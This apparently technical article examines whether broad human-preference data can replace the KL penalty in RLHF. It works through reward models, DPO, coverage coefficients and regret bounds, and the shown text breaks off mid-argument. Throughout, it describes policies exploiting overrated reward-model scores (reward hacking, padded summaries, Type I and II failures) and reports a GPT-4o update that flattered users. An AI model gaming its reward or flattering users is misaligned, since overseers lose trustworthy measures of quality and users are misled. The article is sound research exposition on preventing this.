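# Can broad preference data stop a policy from exploiting its reward model?

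## Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use comparisons because qualities such as tone or safety are hard to capture in a single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

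The reward model is the weak point because it learns from a limited set of comparisons. A policy trained hard to maximize its scores can start producing answers unlike any that people compared, and the scores for those answers may be unreliable. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. Broad and varied comparisons might make that penalty unnecessary, if they left no kinds of answers for which the scores are badly wrong.

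### From comparisons to a reward model

An item of preference data has a prompt, two or more responses, and a label marking which response someone preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record the reason, which could have been the correct name, the caveat or the greater length.

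The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

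A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that returns a single number. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A pair scored in the right order with a gap of 1 costs 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong order costs 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores, such as 100, leaves the loss unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. You therefore can't tell from a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another which answer is better. This ambiguity is harmless for training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that reward functions differing only by a per-prompt constant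 imply the same preferences and, under the penalised objective described below, the same best policy.

Missing comparisons are more serious. Suppose that for one prompt people compared A with B, and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. The loss then fixes the score difference within each pair, but no term in it links the two pairs. A response outside the data, meaning one that appears in no labelled comparison for its prompt, has no term in the loss, so its score depends on how the network generalises from other pairs. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the features the network uses to represent the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B). Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on feature differences, so the comparisons determine the weights only in directions along which the compared responses differ.

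### The penalised objective and its optimum

The language model in training is the policy, written π(y|x): a probability for each response to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures drift between the two. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π, so it is zero when the two agree and grows when π often produces what π_ref rarely would. The standard objective is to maximise

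E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of drift. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty accrues token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word).

Researchers had used the KL penalty in dialogue and music generation before Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought it into RLHF for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used it mainly to stop the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid" (r is the reward model). On style tasks, labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the policy didn't have to learn coherence from the comparisons.

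The KL penalty measures only how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a coding bug once flipped the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the output close to natural language. The model learned to answer every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had rated lowest.

The objective has an exact solution. Define

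π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra turns the objective for each prompt into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_β). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π_β itself. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, calls it the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference policy, multiply each probability by exp(r/β), and rescale.

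This example uses invented numbers and three possible summaries of a forum post. A is adequate, B is good, and C is padded and repetitive. The reference policy produces C once in a hundred tries, but the reward model scores it very highly.

| Response | Reference policy | Learned reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 32% | 0.04% |
| B | 39% | 2 | 57% | 1.3% |
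| C | 1% | 4 | 11% | 98.7% |

At β = 1, the numerators are 0.60·e ≈ 1.63 for A, 0.39·e² ≈ 2.88 for B and 0.01·e⁴ ≈ 0.55 for C, and dividing each by their total of 5.06 gives the percentages. At β = 0.25, every exponent is four times as large. C's numerator becomes 0.01·e¹⁶ ≈ 88,861, against about 33 for A and 1,163 for B, so C's share of the policy's output rises from about 11% to about 99%.

As β goes to 0, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response among those the reference policy can produce at all. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability at any positive β, however high its score. At β = 0 exactly, even that restriction goes, because the reference policy no longer appears in the objective. (Training still starts from it, and Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to stay fairly close to the start even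 without a penalty. That is a tendency of the algorithm, with no bound attached.)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy collapses onto a single best response, or several tied ones, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty therefore serves two purposes, both described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Better preference data could at most serve the second purpose, by keeping the reward model's scores trustworthy, and would not keep the policy's outputs varied.

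### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the closed form to skip the separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), which sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the remaining term into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy π_θ in place of π_β, gives the DPO loss, again averaged over labelled pairs:

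−log σ(β·log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The implicit reward is β·log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely, so a single network serves as both policy and reward model. At β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, an implicit reward gap of 1 between two responses means that training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

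DPO includes the reference policy and β in its loss, so it has no separate KL penalty to switch off. The loss computes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's only for labelled responses.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is optimisation that raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. For example, suppose that the rewards of 1 and 2 for summaries A and B match their true quality, but C is worthless and should score 0. Moving from the reference policy to the optimum at β = 1 raises the average learned reward from 1.42 to 1.89 and average true quality from 1.38 to 1.46. At β = 0.25, the average learned reward rises to 3.97, but average true quality falls to 0.03.

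Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real labellers. They trained summarisation policies at a range of KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

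Whether broader preference data helps depends on what causes over-optimisation, and explanations differ. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call the narrow coverage of the preference data the root cause of misspecified rewards. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, treats over-optimisation as a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem, since the policy can improve on the reward model's own validation data while users get less of what they want. Both can happen. If C scores 4 because no annotator ever saw a summary like it, comparisons that include such summaries will lower the score, but if it scores 4 because annotators like padding, they will reinforce the mistake.

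### The argument for broad data

An alternative to the KL penalty would be useful because the penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, good or bad. If C had been an excellent summary that the reference policy rarely produced, the optimal policy at β = 1 would still have produced it only 11% of the time. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. In one that he worked on, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward, so the final version set β to 0. He connects the trend to the use of rewards that a program can verify. Such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, so these recipes are weak evidence about whether a policy trained on human comparisons needs the penalty.

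For that case, the argument for broad data runs as follows:

1. The reward model is accurate on responses like those that people labelled.
2. Developers can make the preference data broad enough to include whatever the policy might produce.
3. So a policy that maximises the score without a penalty will find responses that are truly good.

Premises 1 and 2 can each fail.

The labels are the first limit on accuracy for labelled kinds of response (premise 1). When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four samples themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 46% of summaries and 38% of sentiment samples, compared with 25% for guessing. The labellers also favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copying is quick to check, and the policy learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues worked more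 closely with their labellers and reached 77% agreement, but their reward model was still biased towards length. Given a summary and a shorter, improved version, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model chose it 62.6% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons added only about 1.1% to validation accuracy.

Labels from real use don't by themselves stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it within days. According to Lambert, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other reward signals.

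The premise must also require more than accuracy on average. In the worked example, the reward model is exactly right on 99% of what the reference policy produces, but the unpenalised policy ends up producing only outputs from the remaining 1%.

Breadth (premise 2) is difficult because there are so many possible responses. Stiennon and colleagues say that their reward model was trained on comparisons from "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries", although they had drawn on several sources, including earlier policies and human writers. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labelled samples, while the policy generated 2 million responses during training. The source of the labelled responses also mattered for summarising Reddit posts, the harder task, but made no clear difference on the style tasks. People preferred summaries from a policy whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons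 of the policy's own output over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output, by 71% to 29%.

Even those style tasks, with continuations of just 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, allow more than 10¹¹² different responses to each prompt, too many for any dataset to list. The data can therefore include what a policy might produce only in the sense that the labelled responses determine the scores of the unlabelled ones. Whether they do depends on how often the policy produces responses that are rare in the data, and on how much those responses have in common with the labelled ones.

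## What it means for preference data to cover a response

"Broad" preference data can mean many comparisons, many prompts or varied responses. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records, use a different idea called coverage. Coverage depends on how often a policy produces responses that are rare in the data. A large, varied dataset can still cover a particular policy badly.

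### Size, breadth and coverage

In the forum-post example, the reference policy usually writes summary A (adequate) or B (good), and writes the padded summary C 1% of the time. Suppose a developer samples two summaries for each of 10,000 posts and asks people to compare each pair.

Sampling ten more pairs for each post would give a more precise estimate of how people rank A against B, but C would still make up 1% of the labelled summaries. Adding 90,000 posts on new subjects would show whether people's tastes vary with the subject, but C would stay at about 1%. Adding summaries from ten other models would make the responses more varied, but if all ten write tersely, padded summaries would become even rarer.

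Coverage depends on both the data and the policy, so you can't establish it from the number or variety of comparisons alone. Each of these datasets gives good coverage of a policy that mixes A and B but poor coverage of one that always writes C.

The size of the dataset still matters, because a finite sample can miss rare responses. A response that turns up once in a million draws has only about a 6% chance of appearing among 60,000 labelled samples, the most that Ziegler and colleagues had.

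### The coverage coefficient

Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the source of the labelled responses produces y for the prompt x. When people compare the reference policy's own samples, μ is the same as π_ref. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = max π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

where the maximum runs over all responses and all prompts that can occur. It equals 1 when π and μ agree, and it is infinite if the policy ever produces a response that μ never does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use an averaged form, which is the mean of the same ratio over responses drawn from the policy:

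C_avg(π) = E[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)], with y drawn from π

When μ is the reference policy, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes C 11% of the time and has a maximum ratio of 10.8 and an average ratio of 2.2. For a policy that always writes C, both ratios are 100. The average is never larger than the maximum and can be far smaller. If a policy produces a response 0.1% of the time that μ produces once in a million draws, and otherwise resembles μ, its maximum ratio is 1,000 but its average is only about 2.

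The coefficient limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when responses come from the policy instead of the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that, in general, the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's responses is at most C(π) times its mean squared error on responses in the data. In the example, the reward model overrates C by 4 points and is right about A and B. Its mean squared error is 1% of 16, or 0.16, on the data and 16 on the policy that always writes C, which is exactly 100 times as large.

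If A, B and C had each supplied a third of the labelled summaries, no policy's coefficient could exceed 3. The same mistake about C would then produce a mean squared error of 5.3 on the data, which would be hard to miss.

### Which policies the data must cover

Guarantees in this field rest on coverage conditions that differ in how many policies must have a low coefficient. All-policy coverage, also called global coverage, requires a low coefficient for every policy that training could produce. KL-ball coverage requires one for every policy within a stated KL divergence of the reference policy, and single-policy coverage for only one good policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes KL-ball coverage as relatively new, whereas all-policy coverage goes back to work from 2008.

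For the summaries, with μ equal to the reference policy and "always write B" as the good policy, the conditions compare as follows.

| Condition | Policies the data must cover | Highest ratio among them |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy coverage | Every mixture of A, B and C | 100 |
| KL-ball coverage, radius 1 | Mixtures with a KL divergence of at most 1 | 36 |
| Single-policy coverage | Always write B | 2.6 |

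All-policy coverage is the strongest condition because it includes every policy in the ball. KL-ball coverage implies single-policy coverage if the good policy lies inside the ball, as it does here with a divergence of 0.94. If it lies outside, neither implies the other. Widening the ball makes KL-ball coverage more demanding. At a radius of 4.6, the ball includes the policy that always writes C, and the highest ratio reaches 100.

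A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that 1% of its output is a response the reference policy produces once in 2.2 million draws. Its KL divergence is about 0.09, but its maximum ratio is about 22,000. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a rare response with an enormous ratio adds little to it. Song and colleagues therefore assume separately that the ratio is reasonably small within the ball.

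### Why the data cannot cover every response

Taken literally, all-policy coverage is unattainable for language. If training could produce any policy, it could produce one that always returns a particular response y, and that policy's ratio is 1/μ(y|x). The probabilities of the N possible responses under μ add up to 1, so at least one response has a probability of 1/N or less. The largest coefficient is therefore at least N, whatever data the developer collects, and giving every response equal probability achieves exactly N. The averaged form has the same lower bound, because its value for a policy that always returns y is also 1/μ(y|x).

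With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are N = 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible responses of 20 tokens. Jiang and Xie describe the same growth for any process that branches like a tree, where A choices at each of H steps make the coefficient at least Aᴴ.

There are far too many possible responses to cover, even if we count only fluent text. That excludes nearly all possible strings, which are gibberish that no sensible policy would write. But if just two tokens could reasonably follow at each step, a 20-token reply would still have about a million versions and a 100-token reply about 10³⁰.

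KL-ball coverage has the same problem if the ball includes every policy within its radius. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from it could produce that response about 0.5% of the time, which is more than 10⁸⁷ times as often. The condition is useful only if something else about training rules such policies out. Single-policy coverage avoids the problem if the good policy mostly produces responses that are reasonably common in the data, but then the data leaves other policies uncovered.

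### Feature coverage

These ratios treat each response as unrelated to the others. In practice, what a reward model learns from one padded summary can affect how it scores another. Feature coverage, which accounts for this, means that the data cover the directions in which responses differ, so the scores of labelled responses determine those of unlabelled ones.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse reward models that score a response y to a prompt x by a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers. They assume that the true reward has the same form, with the same weights w for every prompt. The reward model then has to learn d weights instead of 10⁹⁰ separate scores, and a comparison on one prompt can inform the scores on all the others.

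Labels depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the useful information in a labelled pair lies in the difference between its features, Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). Zhu and colleagues summarise these differences in a covariance matrix:

Σ = the average of ΔΔᵀ over all labelled pairs

For any unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the mean squared difference between compared responses along u. If it is zero, the comparisons contain no information about the reward in that direction. Good feature coverage means uᵀΣu isn't small in any direction along which the policy's responses differ.

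Let g be the difference in features between two responses whose scores you want to compare. Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the learned weights. Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their result implies that, with high probability and leaving out constants,

error in the score difference ≤ √(d/n) · √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

where n is the number of comparisons. The first factor depends on the size of the dataset, while the second depends on how the compared responses differ.

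Suppose the compared responses typically differ by 1 in correctness but by only 0.1 in padding, and the two differences are uncorrelated. For a new pair that differs by 1 in padding alone, the bound is ten times as large as for a pair that differs by 1 in correctness alone. To make up for this, the developer would need 100 times as many comparisons of the same kind, or the same number of comparisons between responses whose padding differs by 1. If the compared responses never differed in padding, no number of comparisons would be enough. Held-out comparisons from the same source would have the same gap, so good validation accuracy wouldn't rule it out.

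Zhu and colleagues also propose using the formula to choose which pair to label next. They would pick the pair with the largest gᵀΣ⁻¹g, which is the one whose difference the existing data covers worst.

Which responses are compared with each other matters even when they share no features. If people have compared A only with B, and C only with D, comparing A with C is enough to link the two pairs. The estimate of the difference between B and D is then the sum of three estimated differences, whose errors can add up.

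### Scoring a response that nobody labelled

An example from Song and colleagues shows how two labelled responses can determine the score of a third. There is no prompt, and each response has two features:

- φ(y₁) = [1, 0]
- φ(y₂) = [1/2, 1/2]
- φ(y₃) = [0, 1]

The data compares y₁ with y₂ but never includes y₃, so the ratio of probabilities is infinite for any policy that produces y₃. However, moving from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by [−1/2, 1/2], and moving from y₂ to y₃ changes them by the same amount. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, it must also change by the same amount in both steps.

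Song and colleagues print the reward weights as [10, 1], which would make y₃ the worst response. Their conclusion that training makes y₃ more likely requires [1, 10], which gives rewards of 1 for y₁, 5.5 for y₂ and 10 for y₃. The comparisons determine the gap of 4.5 between y₁ and y₂. Adding that gap to y₂'s reward gives y₃'s reward, up to a constant that comparisons can't determine.

Now suppose the reference policy produces each response a third of the time and β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(r) and rescales:

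- y₁: e¹ ≈ 2.7, or 0.01% of the total
- y₂: e^5.5 ≈ 245, or 1.1%
- y₃: e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, or 98.9%

The probability of the unlabelled response, y₃, rises from 33% to about 99%, and both labelled responses become less likely. With the weights as printed, the probability of y₃ would fall to 0.01%, which would also be correct. Feature coverage makes the score of y₃ recoverable whether y₃ is a good or bad response.

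The inferred score is still only as precise as the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 4.5 means that people prefer y₂ to y₁ 98.9% of the time. If 99 of 100 annotators chose y₂, the estimated gap would be 4.6, and if 97 did, it would be 3.5. The gap between y₁ and y₃ is twice as large, so its estimate would fall from 9.2 to 7.0. More comparisons of the same pair would reduce this uncertainty without adding breadth.

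Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, with 100 responses described by 16 features each. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which excluded the best one but had features covering all 16 dimensions. After they fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained a policy on it, the best response became more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. The simulation assumed that preferences follow a weighted sum of the features, so the result is not evidence that human preferences do.

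If the assumption is false, the same calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a short, a medium and a very long summary, and people like the medium one best and find the very long one useless. Comparisons of short with medium summaries show only that people prefer the longer one. A reward model that treats quality as proportional to length would still give y₃ the top score, and the policy would still produce it 99% of the time. The comparisons determine the score of y₃ only within the family of reward functions that the model can represent.

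### Paraphrases, formats and languages

Three kinds of unlabelled response show what feature coverage depends on.

A paraphrase seems the easiest new response to cover. In the PRISM example, the preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president. If a policy rewords that answer, the new wording may be missing from the data, and the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability in the data could be enormous or infinite. But if the features φ are nearly the same for both wordings, their scores must also be close, as long as the weights aren't too large. Replacing Ramaphosa's name with Jacob Zuma's makes the answer wrong but leaves most of the words unchanged, so the features must reflect meaning more than wording to keep the paraphrase close to the original and the wrong answer far from it.

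A new format is harder to cover. Suppose every labelled response is written in paragraphs, and the policy starts producing tables. A feature that indicates a table is zero in all the labelled responses, so the comparisons provide no information about its weight, and adding more responses written in paragraphs wouldn't change that. The reward model might score tables higher or lower because of how it was initialised, and an unpenalised policy would produce more or fewer tables as a result.

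Adding tables to the data might not help either. If people always compare one table with another, the table feature cancels out in every pair and its weight remains unknown. A dataset can therefore contain every format and still provide no information about which format people prefer. Estimating the weight requires people to compare tables with paragraphs.

The cancellation is useful when a prompt is in an unlabelled language. Suppose all the labels are for English prompts and the policy receives a question in Zulu. If both candidate answers are in Zulu, any score the reward model attaches to the language itself applies to both and doesn't affect their order. The English comparisons then cover the Zulu pair as long as the model represents the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer the same way in both languages, and Zulu speakers want the same tone as English speakers.

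The coverage coefficient can miss this case because its maximum is taken only over prompts that can occur in the assumed distribution. If that distribution describes the labelled prompts, a dataset of English questions can have a low coefficient without providing any assurance about Zulu. The coefficient becomes infinite if the ratio instead compares how often each prompt and response occur together.

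### Where the features come from

The usefulness of feature coverage depends on the features. Zhu and colleagues assume that φ is known and fixed, but they acknowledge that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, could continue to train its features while learning the reward. Huang and colleagues point out that feature coverage improves on probability ratios only for linear models.

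Jiang and Xie describe a more general coefficient that doesn't require a list of features. For a reward model, it is the largest ratio, across all the errors the model could make, of an error's mean squared size on the policy's responses to its mean squared size on the data's responses. A model that can represent only a few kinds of reward function has few ways to be right on the data and wrong elsewhere. If the model could represent any function, the coefficient would become a ratio of probabilities again, and the counting argument would apply. Broad data can therefore cover unlabelled responses only to the extent that the network can't score similar responses in arbitrarily different ways.

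A pretrained language model probably already represents many of the relevant distinctions, because it has seen tables, padded prose and many languages. But training on preferences can change those representations, and it rewards only distinctions that help predict the labels. If the correct answer is also the longer one in every labelled pair, the network could combine correctness and length into a single feature. Coverage measured with that feature would look excellent, because the feature varies in every comparison, but a long, incorrect answer would still receive a high score.

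For this reason, measuring coverage with the reward model's own features can hide the gaps that matter most. A developer can test for these gaps by leaving one kind of response, such as tables or long incorrect answers, out of the training data and checking the reward model against human comparisons that include it. This test works only for gaps the developer thought to check, and an unpenalised policy may find others.

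## How much coverage a policy needs when nothing penalises drift

If training succeeds completely, a policy with no penalty for drift produces only the responses that the reward model scores highest. The reward model then has to be accurate about both the best responses and the ones that training picks. A developer can try to cover some good responses in advance, but it is much harder to cover the ones that training will pick, because the reward model's mistakes help determine which those are.

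### Splitting the regret into two errors

Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward. Write π* for the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ for the policy with the highest learned reward, which is where unpenalised training leads. The regret of π̂ is the true reward it gives up compared with π*. Adding and subtracting the learned averages splits it into three parts:

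J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ (how far the reward model underrates π*) + (how far it overrates π̂)

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt still has no effect, because it lowers one of these errors by as much as it raises the other.

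In the forum-post example, π* always writes B, the good summary, and π̂ always writes C, the padded one. The reward model scores B correctly at 2, so it doesn't underrate π*. It scores C at 4 when the true reward is 0, so it overrates π̂ by 4. The actual regret is 2, and the bound is 4.

The two errors make different demands on the data. The labels play no part in choosing π*, so single-policy coverage is enough to keep the error in its score small. But training picks π̂ because its score is high, and a score can be high because it is too high. Before collecting the labels, a developer doesn't know which policy will benefit from such a mistake. A guarantee therefore has to limit the error for every policy that could come out on top, and this is why the argument calls for all-policy coverage. (Labelling the policy's own output during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, is a way round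 this, because the new labels cover whichever policy has emerged.)

The coverage coefficient puts a number on the bound. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data is ε, its average error on a policy π is at most ε√C(π), so

regret ≤ ε·[√C(π*) + √C(π̂)]

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a slightly sharper version. They first subtract the reward model's average error for each prompt, since it has no effect on the ranking. If γ is the root-mean-square error that remains, the regret of the greedy policy, their name for π̂, is at most

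2γ·√(C_all − 1)

C_all is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability in the data of the rarest response that could rank first. A response could rank first if at least one reward function that the model can represent would score it highest. If every such function either rises or falls with length, for example, only the shortest and longest responses could rank first. Few reward models are this limited. For a network that could rank almost any response first, C_all is as large as the number of possible responses, which is astronomical.

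In the forum-post example, γ is 0.40 and C_all is 100, so the bound is 7.9, although the actual regret is 2. Lee and colleagues' result holds for any reward model with an error of γ, but they derive their estimates of γ for numerical ratings, not preference labels. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it shows that all-policy coverage is sufficient, but an example is needed to show that a weaker condition can fail.

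### A failure that more data doesn't fix

In their Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses. The policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n > 1. On the same problem, a pessimistic policy, which marks down responses whose scores are uncertain, has regret of at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows.

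The true reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weights of −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for all four responses.) Of the n comparisons people make, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The last column of the table gives the learned rewards for a large n when the comparison of a₂ with a₃ favours the worse response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it | Learned reward after the wrong label |
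|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | [1, 1] | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | [1, 0] | −1 | n | 1.36 |
| a₃ | [0, 0] | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | [0, 1] | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best response, a₄, appears in no comparison, but its absence doesn't cause the problem. It differs from a₃ in exactly the way that a₁ differs from a₂, so the n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ also determine how much better a₄ is than a₃. The data therefore covers a₄ well by the standard of feature coverage.

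The thinly sampled response is a₃, and its one comparison with a₂ is the only evidence about the weight on the first feature. Although a₃ is better by one point, the Bradley-Terry model gives a₂ a 27% chance of winning. If a₂ wins, no other label offsets the result, so the fit makes the weight positive and raises it to the cap that Zhu and colleagues place on the size of the weights. The two worst responses then have the highest scores, and the greedy policy picks a₁, with a regret of 1.

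A 27% chance of losing 1 gives an expected regret of about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues use looser estimates to reach 0.1, and one step of their proof applies only when n exceeds 500. For smaller n, checking their example directly gives an expected regret of at least 0.26, so the theorem's claim still holds.

Increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds 999,000 comparisons of a₁ with a₂. These make the estimate of the second weight very precise, but the first still depends on a single label. Held-out comparisons from the same source would have the same gap in coverage. Collecting 100 comparisons of a₂ with a₃ would reduce the chance of a mistaken majority to less than 1 in 100,000.

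More data can still help despite the theorem, which lets the share of the rare comparison shrink as the dataset grows, so that there is always exactly one. If 1% of comparisons were of a₂ with a₃, a dataset of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them and the failure would disappear. How well the theorem describes preference data for language models therefore depends on whether larger datasets keep adding new kinds of response that appear only once or twice. The enormous number of possible responses makes this plausible, but Zhu and colleagues don't test it.

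### Many thinly labelled responses

In that example, one unlucky label causes the problem. When there are many poor responses, bad luck with any one of them is enough to cause it. The following illustration uses invented numbers, with numerical scores instead of comparisons to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer, whose value the developer knows is exactly 0.8, and 1,000 poor answers, each with a true value of 0.5. The developer estimates each poor answer's value by averaging 25 noisy scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.5/√25 = 0.1.

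A given poor answer has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring above 0.8, because its score must be too high by more than three standard errors. Among 1,000 poor answers, however, the largest error averages about 3.24 standard errors, so the top-scoring poor answer gets about 0.5 + 0.324 ≈ 0.82 on average, which is higher than the good answer's score. At least one poor answer scores above 0.8 about 74% of the time.

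With 100 scores for each answer, the standard error falls to 0.05. The highest-scoring poor answer then gets about 0.66 and loses, and the chance that any poor answer reaches 0.8 is about one in a million.

Each estimate in this example is unbiased, but picking the highest one introduces a bias that average accuracy doesn't show. Even with 25 scores per answer, the estimates rank a randomly chosen poor answer below the good one 99.9% of the time. However, an unpenalised policy picks the answer with the highest estimate, which is usually one of the rare poor answers ranked above the good one.

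Adding variety without adding labels makes the problem worse. With 25,000 scores, a developer could give 250 poor answers 100 scores each, but could give 1,000 only 25 each. Leaving out the other 750 wouldn't be safe either, because the policy could still produce them and the reward model would have no labels for them. Giving all 1,000 answers 100 scores each takes 100,000 scores. Broad data therefore needs enough labels on each kind of response to make a large error unlikely.

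The number of labels needed per answer grows slowly as the number of poor answers increases. With a million poor answers instead of 1,000, the largest error would be about 4.9 standard errors instead of 3.2. Estimates from 100 labels each would still be good enough, since the best-looking poor answer would score about 0.74. The obstacle is the total number of labels, which would rise to 100 million.

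Shared features can reduce the total number of labels needed, because the developer needs enough labels for each feature instead of each answer. Errors in the answers' scores are then no longer independent, which leaves fewer chances for an answer to be overrated by luck. But a single error can affect a whole class of answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, where one wrong weight raised the scores of both a₁ and a₂.

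### Poor responses that look good, and good ones that look poor

The failures so far have come from overrating a poor response. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) also describes the failure that comes from underrating a good one. In Type I reward hacking, the policy moves towards a poor response that is rare in the data and looks better than it is. In Type II reward hacking, the policy moves away from a good response that is rare in the data and looks worse than it is. The two types match the two errors in the regret bound, overrating π̂ and underrating π*.

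Their proofs cover direct preference methods, specifically DPO and four variants, but not a policy that maximises a fitted reward with no penalty. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, SimPO drops the reference policy, χPO, from Huang and colleagues, uses a stronger penalty than KL, and DPO+SFT adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses.

For Type I, Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Nearly all of the N comparisons are between the good response and the first poor one. The second poor response has a 1/N chance of appearing in each comparison, always against the good one. The failure takes two steps:

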